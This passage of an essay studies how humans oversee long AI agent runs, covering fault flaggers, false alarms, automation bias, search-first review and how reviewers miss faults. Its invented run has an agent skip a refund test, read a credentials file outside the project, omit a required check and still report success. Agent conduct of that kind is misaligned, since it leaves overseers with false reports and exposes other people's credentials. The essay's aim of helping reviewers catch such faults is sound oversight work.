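| One step | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.001 | 0.80 |
| Group of 10 | 0.18 | 0.83 | 0.010 | 0.80 |
| Phase of 100 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.095 | 0.82 |

With the 2% flagger, a faulty step is 40 times as likely to get a flag as a sound one, but a phase with a fault is only 1.1 times as likely to get a mark as a phase without one. The reviewer sees marks on 10 or 11 of the 12 phases and learns almost nothing from them.

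The careful flagger raises 1.2 false flags on average, and 57% of its flags are right. The reviewer then sees two or three marked phases, which are worth opening first. But to achieve this, the flagger can wrongly flag only one sound step in a thousand. This accuracy matters much more in long runs than in short ones. In a session of 15 steps, even the flagger that wrongly flags 2% of sound steps would raise a false flag only about a quarter of the time.

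In practice, false flags probably cluster, since a model that wrongly flags one deletion of a temporary folder will flag the next. Clustering leaves more sound phases unmarked, so a mark is slightly stronger evidence of a fault. If only half of the sound phases were marked, about a quarter of the marked phases would contain a fault.

Neither version can flag fault C, the missing integration check, because it has no step to mark.

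The noisy flagger is still useful if its flags appear as a plain list. A reviewer could read the 26 flagged steps in about nine minutes, at twenty seconds each, compared with six hours and forty minutes for the whole trace. The list would contain both faulty steps 64% of the time and at least one 96% of the time. The flags become worthless only when the software shows them as badges on the phase lines.

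### Cue reliability

*Cue reliability* is how often highlights are right, counting both false alarms and misses as errors. A single reliability figure can be misleading. The noisy flagger classifies 98% of the steps correctly, but 94% of its flags are wrong and it misses 20% of the faults.

Below a certain reliability, an automated alert does more harm than good. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* puts this threshold at around 0.75, citing Maltz and Shinar (2003) and Wickens and Dixon (2007). An aid that is more reliable than the person helps them do better than they would alone, but not as well as if they simply obeyed it. People depend less on an aid as it gets worse, but below the threshold they may still depend on it when they would do better to ignore it.

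The threshold doesn't transfer directly to agent runs. The same paper gives it as a *d′* of 1.35, where d′ measures how well an aid separates targets from everything else, regardless of how readily it raises an alert. The two figures agree if the aid is right 75% of the time both when there is a target and when there isn't. On the invented run, such an aid would flag on average 1.5 faulty steps and 300 sound ones. The noisy flagger has a d′ of 2.9, far above the threshold, and still marks nearly every phase because so few steps are faulty.

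A designer can usually reduce missed faults only by accepting more false alarms, and vice versa. Wickens, Dixon and Johnson (2006), in *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, studied where to set this balance in an aircraft simulator, where an automated aid searched for military targets alongside a person. The two errors also mislead people in different ways. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, use *automation bias* to mean following wrong advice and *complacency* to mean failing to notice that advice is missing. A reviewer with automation bias would accept a flagged step as faulty without checking it, while a complacent reviewer would skip phase 10 because it has no mark.

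### Attentional tunneling

Highlights can also cause *attentional tunneling*, in which people focus on highlighted items for so long that they miss others. Much of the early evidence comes from military displays that point a soldier or pilot to a target.

Yeh, Wickens and Seagull ran two experiments with see-through helmet displays in *Target cuing in visual search* (1999). They varied whether the target cue was anchored to the scene or to the screen and whether people expected the target. In *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001), Yeh and Wickens had sixteen military personnel pilot an unmanned aircraft and search for camouflaged targets, some of which the display cued. The cues were always right in one condition and right 75% of the time in the other.

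In her doctoral thesis, *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (2000), Yeh reported that cues helped people find the targets they expected but drew their attention away from unexpected ones. People noticed an unexpected target next to a cued object more often when the cues were only partly reliable.

So in a layered summary, a better flagger could make reviewers worse at finding the faults it misses. About a third of the time, the careful flagger catches only one of the two faults. If it flags step 731 and misses step 902, phase 10 probably has no mark, and a reviewer who has learned to trust the marks has little reason to open it.

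### What happened with mammograms

Breast screening has used highlights for decades. In *computer-aided detection* (CAD), software marks areas of a mammogram that may show cancer, and a radiologist decides what to do about them. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, cites an estimate that CAD costs more than $400 million a year.

False marks also add up in mammography. A screening case normally has four images, so it resembles a phase line with four segments beneath it. If the software makes an average of half a false mark per image, scattered at random, 86% of normal cases will have at least one. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* tested such software on cancers that earlier screening had missed, along with normal cases. The software left only 17.9% of the normal cases unmarked, but it marked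 90.9% of the cases in which the earlier readers had made a real mistake. Radiologists recalled 16.9% of the normal cases without the software and 23.9% with it.

*Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting* (Kneusel and Mozer, 2016) reviews how marks on an image affect the person reading it. In a 1993 study by Krupinski and colleagues, circles on chest X-rays contained a tumour only half the time, so they gave no information. Radiology residents still judged the circled areas better than they did without circles, but they found fewer tumours outside them. Zheng and colleagues (2001) tested certified radiologists with marking software of varying accuracy. The marks helped when the software caught 90% of the abnormalities and averaged half a false mark per image. When it caught fewer or made more false marks, the radiologists did worse, mainly because they missed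 more of the unmarked abnormalities. Alberdi and colleagues (2004) found that when the software erred, a mark in the wrong place led to twice as many missed cancers as no mark at all.

Radiologists also treated the absence of a mark as information. According to Patient Care, a magazine for doctors, Stephen Taplin's team gave radiologists 341 mammograms selected from more than 56,000. When the software left a visible lesion unmarked, they were less likely to recommend further tests than when they worked without the software. Taplin thought they may have trusted the software's interpretation over their own.

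The results of computer-aided detection (CAD) in ordinary clinics are mixed at best. *Interpretation time for screening mammography* describes CAD as notorious for false marks. It cites a 2011 study that found more false alarms and no significant gain in detection, and a later study by some of the same researchers in which invasive cancers were found at earlier stages. Kneusel and Mozer cite a large study by Lehman and colleagues (2016) that found no improvement in diagnostic accuracy on any measure.

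### Highlights in AI output

Few recent experiments have tested highlights in AI output, apart from the annotations in studies of Magentic-UI, Microsoft's interface for supervising web agents. In *HoT* (2025), a model highlighted the facts in its reasoning that came from the question. Sixty-three students each checked ten answers to arithmetic and reading-comprehension problems, with or without these highlights. Students checked faster with the highlights, but the highlights also tended to make them believe wrong answers.

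Those highlights marked support for an answer, while a flagger marks suspicion, so the effect on a reviewer of agent runs may differ. But either kind of highlight can make the rest of the text look more trustworthy than it is. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for estimating how uncertain a model is about each part of its answer, warns that users may assume the unhighlighted passages have been checked, though it doesn't report testing this with readers. The danger is greatest when a model repeats the same false claim every time it is asked, because methods based on consistency then assign the claim very low uncertainty. The same could happen when an agent skips a test and nothing in its text suggests hesitation.

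### From pictures to traces

Radiologists search an image for a known kind of object, while a reviewer reads text and may not know what a fault would look like. Some differences between the two jobs could make highlights affect a reviewer's attention more than a radiologist's, and others could make them affect it less.

Some differences between images and text make highlights safer in text. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, suggest that a box on an X-ray may hide useful patterns in the tissue it covers, but a badge can sit beside a line of text without covering anything. A text flag can also include a reason that the reviewer can check in seconds, such as "Read a file outside the project folder", which a red box doesn't provide.

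In other ways, highlights are more dangerous in a run summary than on an X-ray. The unmarked part of an X-ray stays on the screen, where the reader may still notice it, but the unmarked steps of a run are hidden under closed lines, so a reviewer who opens only marked lines cannot notice them. Tunneling was also worst for unexpected targets, and most of what a reviewer needs to find is unexpected.

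Rarity affects both jobs. Kunar cites an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when they appeared on half of the trials, 16% when they appeared on a tenth, and 30% when they appeared on a hundredth. In the noisy flagger's list, only one flag in sixteen is right, so after a dozen harmless flags a reviewer is likely to glance at the skip marker on the refund test and move on. There is also some direct evidence from text. *HoT* cites a 2019 study by Ramírez and colleagues in which good highlights saved people time on classification tasks and poor highlights reduced their accuracy. It seems reasonable to expect bad highlights to do harm in traces too, though nobody can say how much.

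### Graded marks

A badge is only present or absent, so it doesn't show how confident the flagger was. Kneusel and Mozer tested whether showing that confidence helps. Their *hard* highlights were boxes drawn wherever a classifier's confidence reached 0.5. Their *soft* highlights coloured the image more strongly where the classifier was more confident.

In two of the seven experiments, paid online workers searched satellite photographs for a McDonald's restaurant. Two-thirds of the images contained one. Ninety people completed each experiment. In one experiment, a buzzer sounded as soon as they clicked on the wrong place, while in the other they learned the result only after answering.

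| | No highlights | Boxes | Shading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants found, immediate feedback | 43.9% | 62.8% | 70.7% |
| Restaurants found, feedback afterwards | 18% | 29% | 34% |
| Time before giving up on an image without one, immediate feedback | 9.4 s | 9.6 s | 11.3 s |

The boxes helped even though most of them were wrong, since images had six boxes on average and never more than one restaurant. This supports using a plain list of flagged steps, where a false flag takes little effort to check. Kneusel and Mozer had expected the boxes to make people miss restaurants outside them, as the mammography studies suggested, but found no such effect. Shading worked better than boxes even for restaurants that the classifier had scored below 0.5.

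The advantage of shading over boxes was less certain without the buzzer. Shading and boxes both made people more likely to pick a restaurant in an image that had none. On a combined measure of hits and false alarms, shading's advantage was marginally significant (p = 0.057). The participants were novices at reading satellite images, and Kneusel and Mozer leave open how much experts would gain.

For the invented run, suppose the flagger's scores for sound and faulty steps follow two normal curves, far enough apart that it flags 80% of faulty steps and 2% of sound ones. Only about two of the 1,198 sound steps would then score higher than a typical faulty step. If each phase line took the shade of its highest-scoring step, 17% of sound phases would look at least as dark as the phase containing that faulty step, whereas badges mark 87% of sound phases. Half of the faulty steps would score lower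 than the typical one, so a pale phase could still contain a fault.

People don't make full use of graded advice either. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, an aid with a d′ of 3, about as good as the noisy flagger, showed an estimate of certainty with each judgement. People combined the aid's judgements with their own in close to the least efficient way, and did so much less well than pairs of people working together. A language model's stated confidence may be a poor guide to how often it is right, so a team should check the scores against known faults before using them to colour steps.

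### Stated error rates and counts

An easier remedy is to tell reviewers that the marks are often wrong. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, tested this with people they had trained to spot cancers in mammograms, 40 in each experiment. Half of each group read about the benefits of the marks and half about their drawbacks. A mild warning that using the marks incorrectly was likely to make people miss a cancer had no effect.

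A much stronger message said that the marks were often incorrect and told people to ignore them. When half the images contained a cancer, people then raised fewer false alarms and missed fewer cancers that lay outside a misplaced mark, though the difference in missed cancers was only just significant (p = 0.04). When only 10% of images contained a cancer, which is closer to real screening, the message reduced false alarms but not missed cancers. A warning that strong would also be odd in an interface, since a team that wants reviewers to ignore the highlights could leave them out.

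A measured error rate, such as "about 1 in 16 of these flags is right", is more useful than a general warning, although Kunar and Watson didn't test showing such a rate. The rate has to apply to the level of the summary the reviewer is looking at. In the invented run, about 18% of the phases that the noisy flagger marks contain a fault, compared with 17% of all phases. Badges on phases are therefore almost no help in finding faults, and a designer who calculates this rate will probably remove them.

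Replacing badges with counts of flagged steps helps less than one might expect. "Phase 8: 3 flagged steps" gives the reviewer more information than a red dot, but the count varies a lot by chance. The noisy flagger raises an average of two false flags in a phase with no faulty steps. Such a phase shows three or more flags 32% of the time, compared with 54% for a phase with one faulty step. Sorting phases by count would therefore often put a sound one first. The summary should at least show the number of flags expected by chance next to each count.

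The wording of the flagger's prompt can also distort how many steps it flags. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) gives examples from models looking for language errors in a text. GPT-4o reported one error when the prompt named no number and six when it mentioned six, making up the number with trivia such as the spacing around full stops. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 11 errors to two when the prompt mentioned two. Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, reported two errors when the prompt mentioned five. Asking for "the five most suspicious steps in each phase" is therefore a bad idea, because some models will find five in a phase that has none, and every phase will again have a mark.

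### Marks after a first reading

The software can also hide the highlights until the reviewer has looked without them. The US Food and Drug Administration requires this order for CAD, according to Kunar. Kneusel and Mozer describe a study by Zheng and colleagues (2004) in which marks had little effect, good or bad, if they appeared after a radiologist's first interpretation. When the marks appeared with the image, radiologists found fewer of the unmarked abnormalities.

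Kunar tested when to show the marks, using 20 untrained students. They saw the marks either at once or only after giving a first answer, which they could then change. In each condition, they judged 1,000 mammograms, 100 of which contained a cancer. The marks were right for 60 of the cancers, in the wrong place for 20 and absent for 20. The students missed 29% of cancers with immediate marks and 21% with delayed ones, and their false alarms didn't differ significantly. But when the mark was right, they missed 6% with immediate marks and 11% with delayed ones, perhaps because they had already committed to an answer before seeing the delayed marks.

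The gain came from the misplaced marks, and there is reason to doubt it. Students answered only "present" or "absent", without pointing to the cancer. Their second answers took about half a second, so they can't have searched the image again. Some probably saw a box in the wrong place, assumed the software had spotted something they had missed, and changed their answer to "present", which counted as finding the cancer. A reviewer of an agent run has to name the faulty step, so correctly guessing that there is a fault wouldn't be enough.

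Another group of students could choose whether to see the marks after their first answer. They looked at the marks on only 34% of trials, so an optional "show flags" button may go largely unused. They missed 32% of cancers, compared with 26% when the marks appeared immediately, but raised far fewer false alarms. Du-Crow and colleagues found that people who knew marks would follow looked at less of the image during their first reading than people who expected no marks.

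A short first reading still seems worth trying for agent runs because the 12 phase lines take only about 48 seconds to read. The reviewer could then choose which phases to open, and the software could automatically show the flagged steps in one list, ranked by score. Events that already have their own line at the top level, such as the read outside the project folder, should stay visible throughout.

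## Starting from an overview or starting from a search

A reviewer who begins with the 12 phase lines of the invented run may learn nothing about the credentials file, because the line for phase 10 may read only "Updated the database settings". A reviewer who searches the trace for "credentials" reaches step 902 in seconds. A search covers the full trace, including whatever the summarizing model left out, but the reviewer has to think of the right word to search for. Researchers in information visualization have argued about this choice for two decades, mostly by criticizing Shneiderman's rule that the overview should come first.

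### How good the evidence for "overview first" is

*Beyond Guidelines* (Craft and Cairns, 2005) reviewed how 52 works that cited Shneiderman's paper had used it. Thirty-four described new visualization tools, whose designers mostly cited the mantra as a justification without explaining how they had applied it. Craft and Cairns found no study that had validated the mantra. One evaluation compared three displays by whether they supported Shneiderman's seven tasks, although nobody had tested whether displays that support those tasks work better.

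Craft and Cairns accept that designers have built useful tools with the mantra. They also suggest that it might work because some patterns are visible only in the whole collection, and a user who sees them first knows what to filter out. That reason is weaker for a text summary, which shows only the patterns its writer kept.

Hornbæk and Hertzum (2011), in *The notion of overview in information visualization*, found that researchers use "overview" to mean two different things. They coded 1,391 sentences from 60 papers published between 2000 and 2008. In 81% of the sentences, "overview" meant a part of the screen, and in 14% it meant an awareness of the information that the user gains. They think designers tend to assume that the display produces the awareness. A reviewer who has read 12 phase lines has had an overview on the screen but may still not know what happened in the run.

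They also quote a demanding definition by Greene and colleagues, who wrote in 2000 that a good overview lets users appreciate which kinds of objects are *not* in the collection. By that standard, an overview of the invented run would have to show that the agent never ran the integration check, and phase lines written only from the recorded steps don't show that.

### Experiments with and without an overview

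Sixteen of the papers that Hornbæk and Hertzum reviewed reported experiments comparing interfaces with and without an overview, with 23 comparisons in all. People worked faster with the overview in half of the comparisons that measured time, and slower in four. They made fewer errors with the overview in two of the 17 comparisons that measured errors, and more in three. The clearest result was that people liked overviews.

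Whether an overview helps seems to depend on the task. *Navigation Patterns and Usability of Zoomable User Interfaces* (Hornbæk, Bederson and Plaisant, 2002) summarizes an experiment by Hornbæk and Frøkjær in which 21 people read electronic documents. Readers with an overview of the document wrote better essays about its content than readers with only the text, but they were 20% slower at answering a specific question. All but one of the 21 preferred having the overview.

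Hornbæk and colleagues had 32 people solve ten tasks on each of two maps by zooming and panning. One interface also had a small window in the corner that showed the whole map and marked the current position. People solved the tasks equally well with and without this window, and 80% preferred to have it. On one map, they were faster and remembered more objects without it. People who switched between the window and the main view took longer.

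The overview window slowed people down on the map that was organized in several levels, where zooming in brought up new features. Hornbæk and colleagues suspect that these levels guided people well enough to make the window redundant. A layered summary is organized in much the same way, so a separate overview of the run beside it may add little. Both interfaces opened on the whole map, so the experiment tested only whether an overview should stay on the screen, not whether people should start with one.

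The comparison closest to reviewing an agent run is a 2007 study by Thompson and colleagues, described by Hornbæk and Hertzum. Participants received alerts about possible attacks on a computer network and had to find each alert's cause and decide whether an attack had taken place. They were slower and less accurate with a visual overview than with a text interface that let them query the details with commands. However, Thompson and colleagues reported that the overview was better for discovering new attacks. If these results hold for agent runs, a reviewer with a specific concern should search, and one without should start with the overview.

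### When the reviewer already has a question

The best-known alternative to starting from an overview is starting from a search. In *Search, Show Context, Expand on Demand*, van Ham and Perer (2009) point out that many people who work with large networks don't care about the overall structure. A fraud analyst wants to know which accounts are connected to one suspicious account, and a programmer wants to know what depends on the code they are about to change. They should search for that item, look at its immediate surroundings, and expand them in whichever direction looks promising.

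One objection is that this person already has a starting point, and somebody had to suspect the account first. Van Ham and Perer accept that without an overview to browse, the user has to search for a starting item. They also concede that people who see only the surroundings of one item struggle to tell where they are in the whole.

They also argue that a network may be too large to send to the user's computer, and that privacy rules may keep even the designers from seeing all of it. Size is less of a problem for agent runs, because a model has to read the trace only once to summarize it from the bottom up, and the agent's own model has already processed the same text. The access argument is stronger, because an outside auditor may have permission to search a company's traces for certain commands but not to read them all or send them to a model for summarizing.

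Van Ham and Perer also object that overviews of large networks are either cluttered or so abstract that nobody can say what a cluster means. Lam, Munzner and Kincaid (2007), in *Overview use in multiple visual information resolution interfaces*, explain that an overview leaves out detail to fit more in, and its designer assumes that users will still pick the right regions to examine. Text summaries can partly address this problem by including lines that name the unusual step.

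Other researchers have changed the order. Daniel Keim's version of the mantra starts with automatic analysis, so the first display shows what the analysis selected as important. For an agent run, that would be a list of flagged steps, with some false alarms and misses. Luciani and colleagues (2018) proposed showing details first and the overview last. That order best suits people who can judge a single item on sight, such as a developer who knows the refund tests well and would rather open the changes to them than read about phase 8.

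### Degree of interest, step by step

A search result needs context. Step 902 on its own is a file read, and the reviewer will want to know what the agent was doing at the time and what it did with the contents. The *degree of interest* function is a rule for choosing that context. George Furnas introduced it for fisheye displays. The function gives each item $x$ a score that depends on the item in focus, $y$:

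$$\mathrm{DOI}(x \mid y) = \mathrm{API}(x) + D(x,y)$$

API stands for *a priori* interest, the item's general importance regardless of what the user is looking at. $D$ falls as the item gets farther from the focus. In a tree, a simple choice is to set API to the negative of the item's depth below the top, and $D$ to the negative of the number of links between the item and the focus. The display shows only the items whose score reaches a threshold.

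The invented run's summary is a tree with the whole run at the top, then phases, groups and steps. If the reviewer's search leads to step 902, the scores are as follows.

| Item | Levels below the top | Links from step 902 | Degree of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 902 | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| Group 1 of phase 10 | 2 | 1 | −3 |
| Phase 10 | 1 | 2 | −3 |
| Whole run | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| Step 903 | 3 | 2 | −5 |
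| Group 2 of phase 10 | 2 | 3 | −5 |
| Phase 8 | 1 | 4 | −5 |
| Step 731 | 3 | 6 | −9 |

With a threshold of −3, the display shows only step 902 and the lines above it. With a threshold of −5, it also shows the other 11 phases, the other nine groups in phase 10 and the other nine steps in step 902's group. Apart from the line for the whole run, the display then has the same 32 lines that a reviewer sees after drilling down to step 902 from the top. So a search doesn't need a separate interface, because the software can open the tree at the result and the reviewer can continue as if they had drilled down.

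A tree leaves out other connections, though. Two steps that touched the same file may be hundreds of steps apart and in different phases. Van Ham and Perer therefore extended the function to networks, in which any item can link to any other, and added a term for the user's search $z$:

$$\mathrm{DOI}(x \mid y,z) = \mathrm{API}_{\text{diff}}(x) + \mathrm{UI}_{\text{diff}}(x,z) + D(x,y)$$

UI, or user interest, is high for items that match the search. The subscript "diff" means that interest spreads from each item to its neighbours $N(x)$:

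$$\mathrm{API}_{\text{diff}}(x)=\max\Big(\mathrm{API}(x),\ \max_{n\in N(x)}\frac{\delta}{\mathrm{EI}(e,x,n)}\,\mathrm{API}_{\text{diff}}(n)\Big)$$

An item keeps its own score unless a fraction of a neighbour's score is higher. The diffusion factor $\delta$ lies between 0 and 1, and EI is a penalty for following the link $e$ between the two items. The same rule applies to UI. Van Ham and Perer spread the scores this way because interesting items in a network often sit behind dull ones. A program that starts at the focus and looks only at neighbouring items would stop before reaching them.

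Suppose the agent in the invented run committed its changes to the project's repository at step 1,095. Two steps are neighbours if one directly follows the other or if both touched the same file. In this example, reading a file has an importance of 0, editing one has 1 and committing has 2. A match with the search for "credentials" scores 4, $\delta$ is 0.5, and every link has a length of 1. Each arrow points from a score before spreading to the score after it.

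| Step | What the agent did | API | UI | Links from 902 | Degree of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 902 | Read a credentials file outside the project | 0 → 0.5 | 4 → 4 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 901 | Read the database settings | 0 → 1 | 0 → 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 903 | Edited the database settings | 1 → 1 | 0 → 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1,095 | Committed the changed files | 2 → 2 | 0 → 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 900 | Edited the upgrade guide | 1 → 1 | 0 → 1 | 2 | 0 |
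| 904 | Read the database settings | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 | 2 | 0 |

To build the display, the program starts with the focus and repeatedly adds the neighbouring item with the highest score until it reaches a size limit. With a limit of four, it shows steps 902, 901, 903 and 1,095. The commit at step 1,095 comes almost 200 steps later and doesn't contain the word "credentials", but it may matter. If the agent copied the password into the settings at step 903, the commit stored it in the repository's history. Without spreading, steps 900 and 901 would have had the same score, and the edit to the guide could have replaced the settings file in the display.

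The weights are invented, and the result depends on them. A step that touched many files, such as a commit, also tends to appear in every result because it is close to everything. Van Ham and Perer had the same problem when they tested their method on more than 300,000 US court cases linked by 3.3 million citations. They capped the importance a case could gain from citations because heavily cited cases on procedure kept appearing.

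Van Ham and Perer's best example is a search for "religion" and "discrimination", from which the user chose a case from 1980. The display included an important Supreme Court ruling on employment discrimination that didn't match the search and had no direct link to the chosen case. The chosen case had 2,345 others within two links, too many to look through. They call their evidence anecdotal, since it consists of four such scenarios, with no comparison to another tool.

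Later researchers kept the idea and changed what counts as interesting. *Facets* (Pienta, Kahng and colleagues) ranks neighbours partly by how much they differ from the rest of the network and partly by what the user has already explored. Ranking by difference seems useful for agent runs, because it would highlight events such as the only read outside the project folder. Participants in the study found the tool easy to use, but that doesn't show that they found more with it. *A Modular Degree-of-Interest Specification for the Visual Analysis of Large Dynamic Networks* (Abello, Hadlak and colleagues, 2013) extends the degree-of-interest function to networks that change over time, which would suit a run that is still in progress.

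### Searching a run by word or question

The simplest search-first review takes its search terms from the instruction, with a search for each requirement. A search for "skip" in the edits to test files finds step 731, and a search for paths outside the project folder finds step 902. A search for the command that runs the integration check finds nothing, which is the evidence of the third fault, unless the agent ran the check under another name.

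These searches don't use a summary, so they can't miss a fault because a model left it out, but they do depend on the reviewer's choice of words. A search for "credentials" might have missed the credentials file if it had been called `db.conf`. A search can also return too much. "Test" would match at least the 240 steps that touched test files, which would take 80 minutes to read at twenty seconds a step.

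The layered summary can help with long lists of results. If the software shows the number of matches beside each phase line, the reviewer can see that the agent edited the refund tests only in phase 8. The surroundings of a match also help the reviewer rule it out. In one of van Ham and Perer's scenarios, someone looking for cases about biological evolution picked one about the "evolution of common law". The display made the mistake apparent because the cluster of cases about biological evolution was seven links away.

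A reviewer can also ask a model a question, such as whether the agent read anything outside the project folder. The reviewer then doesn't have to guess the exact word to search for, but the answer is only as reliable as the model's reading of the trace. If the model answers yes and gives a step number, the reviewer can check by opening that step. A no answer comes with no step to open, so a reviewer who cares about it should ask for the list of paths the model checked, or have a program produce one.

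### Following a claim back to its evidence

A reviewer who doesn't know what to search for can begin with what the agent reported. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a tool for this kind of review. The tool runs alongside an ordinary session of the coding agent Codex and copies the session's transcript. A program turns the transcript into *Trace Records*, which preserve what happened. A model then groups the records into *Evidence Nodes*, such as a command with its output, and groups those into *Workflow Nodes*, such as a phase of inspection or validation.

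The model also links these nodes. A step *uses* or *produces* a file, a change is *checked_by* a test, and a result *supports* a claim. The reviewer picks a claim in the final report, follows its *supports* links back to a test run or a changed file, and opens the original record.

In one of the two case studies, the agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for working with graphs, to find a shortest path that visits given points in order. The first version passed its tests. The agent then checked how similar functions handle missing points, added a guard for that case, wrote a test for it and ran the tests again. The final status showed one passing run. In the graph, the reviewer could see which run had tested which behaviour, and so what the reported pass covered.

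In the invented run, the reviewer would start from the claim that the test suite shows no failures. That claim links back to the final test run, whose output lists a skipped test. From there, the reviewer could follow the test file to step 731. The claim that the upgrade is complete might lead to the database settings and then to the credentials file. No link would lead to the integration check, so the reviewer would have to compare the validation phases with the instruction to notice that it is missing.

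The links are the weak point. Kim and colleagues warn that the model's choices "can be incomplete, unstable, or wrong", and they keep the records visible so that reviewers can check the graph itself. They reported what the graph showed in two sessions but didn't test whether it helped other reviewers find more problems. A claim-first review also misses actions that support no claim. If an agent deleted an unrelated folder, no path from the final report would lead to that deletion. Closing reports mention so few of an agent's actions that this kind of review probably misses many of them.

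### Tracing a bad outcome to the steps that formed it

When the outcome is known to be wrong, the review can start there. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) automates this for failed runs in which several agents work together. It works backward from the final result and selects the steps that contributed to it.

The method first keeps every step taken by the agent that produced the result. Then it finds the last other agent to act before the result and keeps those of its steps that fed into the result, directly or through its own earlier steps. Finally, it adds the steps in which the remaining agents supplied instructions or inputs. A program finds the connections by looking for handoffs, such as one agent assigning work to another, and for distinctive numbers, identifiers or quoted phrases that recur. It ignores anything that appears in more than about a quarter of the records. A model then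 reads the selected steps in detail, together with a brief outline of the whole run, and names the decisive error.

Luo and colleagues tested the method on the 1,140 failed runs collected by Zhang and colleagues. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it named the exact step in 21.8% of runs and used about 22,000 tokens per run, compared with 53,000 for reading the whole log. When they let the model choose from all the steps instead of the selected ones, accuracy fell to 19.7%, so tracing backward improved accuracy by only about two percentage points.

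Zhang and colleagues' own method, which starts from an outline of segment summaries, named the exact step in 24.1% of the same runs using an earlier DeepSeek model. The two starting points performed about equally well, but the comparison is rough. Reading the whole log scored 7.6% in one paper and 1.4% in the other, so the test conditions clearly differed.

The method's main lesson for a person is to trace distinctive content through the run. If refunds fail a month after the upgrade, the developer can search for the name of the refund test and read every step that mentions it, in reverse order. The rules for choosing steps are less useful in a run with a single agent, because that agent produced the result and the first rule would keep all 1,200 of its steps.

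### Which start suits which review

A reviewer diagnosing a known failure should start with a search, because the symptom provides the search terms. They can turn to the overview later to see what the agent was trying to do at the point the search found.

An audit for unauthorized actions should also start with a search, but a program should run it, so that the auditor doesn't have to think of every path, host and account. The result is a kind of overview too, but the program computes it from every step, so it omits nothing that the trace records.

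A reviewer deciding whether to approve a result would naturally start with the agent's claims and the requirements in the instruction. Each requirement should lead to a step that met it. The reviewer can put off reading the overview until a requirement has no such step or the step looks odd.

A reviewer needs to start from an overview only when the question is whether anything went wrong at all. They have no symptom, no list of permissions and perhaps no precise requirement to search for. An overview can point them to problems, but only those it retains. With the invented retention figure of 64% for a summary written from the bottom up, the top level would give no sign of a given fault about a third of the time.

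Running a few fixed searches before reading the overview would catch some of these faults. Searches for skipped tests, failed commands and paths outside the project take seconds, and a team can add a new one whenever it finds a new kind of fault. They won't find a fault like the altered scoring function, because nobody would have written a search for it in advance.

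## Why reviewers stop at the top, and how to decide what to open

A reviewer who starts with the 12 phase lines of the invented run could keep reading for more than six hours. Most people will stop long before that, some out of carelessness. Even a careful reviewer has reason to stop early, because more time on one run leaves less for everything else.

### When to leave a patch

Information foraging theory deals with this kind of decision. Pirolli and Card (1995), in *Information Foraging in Information Access Environments*, derived it from biologists' models of how animals look for food. An elk's food grows in patches, walking between patches takes energy, and at some point the food left in a patch is no longer worth staying for. People looking for information likewise weigh what they learn against the effort of learning it. Pirolli and Card (1999), in *Information foraging*, developed separate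 models of how long to stay with one cluster of information, how people judge value from nearby cues (the information scent described earlier), and which items are worth pursuing.

The rule for leaving a patch is the *marginal value theorem*, which the ecologist Eric Charnov published in 1976. A forager does best by leaving when the patch's current rate of gain falls to the average rate across the whole habitat, including the time spent travelling. If all patches are alike, $g(t)$ is the gain after $t$ minutes in a patch and $\tau$ is the travel time, the best moment to leave, $t^*$, satisfies

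$$g'(t^*)=\frac{g(t^*)}{\tau+t^*}$$

Suppose a developer is reviewing a queue of finished runs, and each yields 8 useful facts in the first minute of reading, then 5, 3, 2 and 1 in the next four minutes. The last two columns give the facts learned per minute if the developer leaves every run at that point, counting the time needed to get into the next one.

| Minutes in the run | New facts in the last minute | Total facts | Average, 1 minute to switch | Average, 4 minutes to switch |
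|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 4.00 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 5 | 13 | 4.33 | 2.17 |
| 3 | 3 | 16 | 4.00 | 2.29 |
| 4 | 2 | 18 | 3.60 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 1 | 19 | 3.17 | 2.11 |

If switching runs takes one minute, the developer should leave after two minutes, because a third would bring only 3 facts when the average is 4.33 per minute. If switching takes four minutes, the developer should stay for three. So making the next run quicker to reach, for example with a tidy queue, also gives people a reason to leave the current one sooner.

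A good top level has the same effect. If it delivers 14 of the 19 facts in the first minute, and the next four minutes add 2, 1, 1 and 1, the best time to leave falls to one minute. The developer learns faster and sees less of the run, which is the purpose of progressive disclosure. This works against a reviewer only because learning facts about a run is different from finding its faults. The first 14 facts are the ones that were easy for the summarizing model to state.

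### When a smooth line isn't worth opening

The same reasoning applies to a single line. Reading the ten steps beneath a group line takes 200 seconds at twenty seconds a step. If finding a fault today saves two hours of repair later, opening the line saves time on average only when the chance of a fault beneath it is above 2.8%.

Two of the 120 groups in the invented run (1.7%) contain a faulty step. Before the reviewer reads the group lines, opening a group at random saves two minutes on average but takes more than three. If the lines show a sign of a fault for 80% of faulty groups and never for sound ones, a group whose line shows no sign has only about a 0.3% chance of containing a fault, and opening it saves 24 seconds on average.

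So a reviewer who reads "Resolved failures in the refund tests" and moves on has made a reasonable choice, even though that line covers step 731. The line has weak scent because it describes a success and includes nothing odd. A better summarizer makes skipping the line more reasonable, because a line that mentions no problem is then more likely to cover sound work. But reviewers also become less likely to find the faults the summarizer does miss, as happens with reliable highlights.

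Opening a silent line becomes worth a reviewer's time once a fault would take about 16 hours to repair. A leaked database password could easily do more harm than that, but mostly to other people, such as the colleagues who have to replace it or the customers whose data it protected. Telling reviewers to be more careful doesn't change this tradeoff, so a team that wants silent lines opened has to make opening them part of the job.

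### The chance of finding the skipped test

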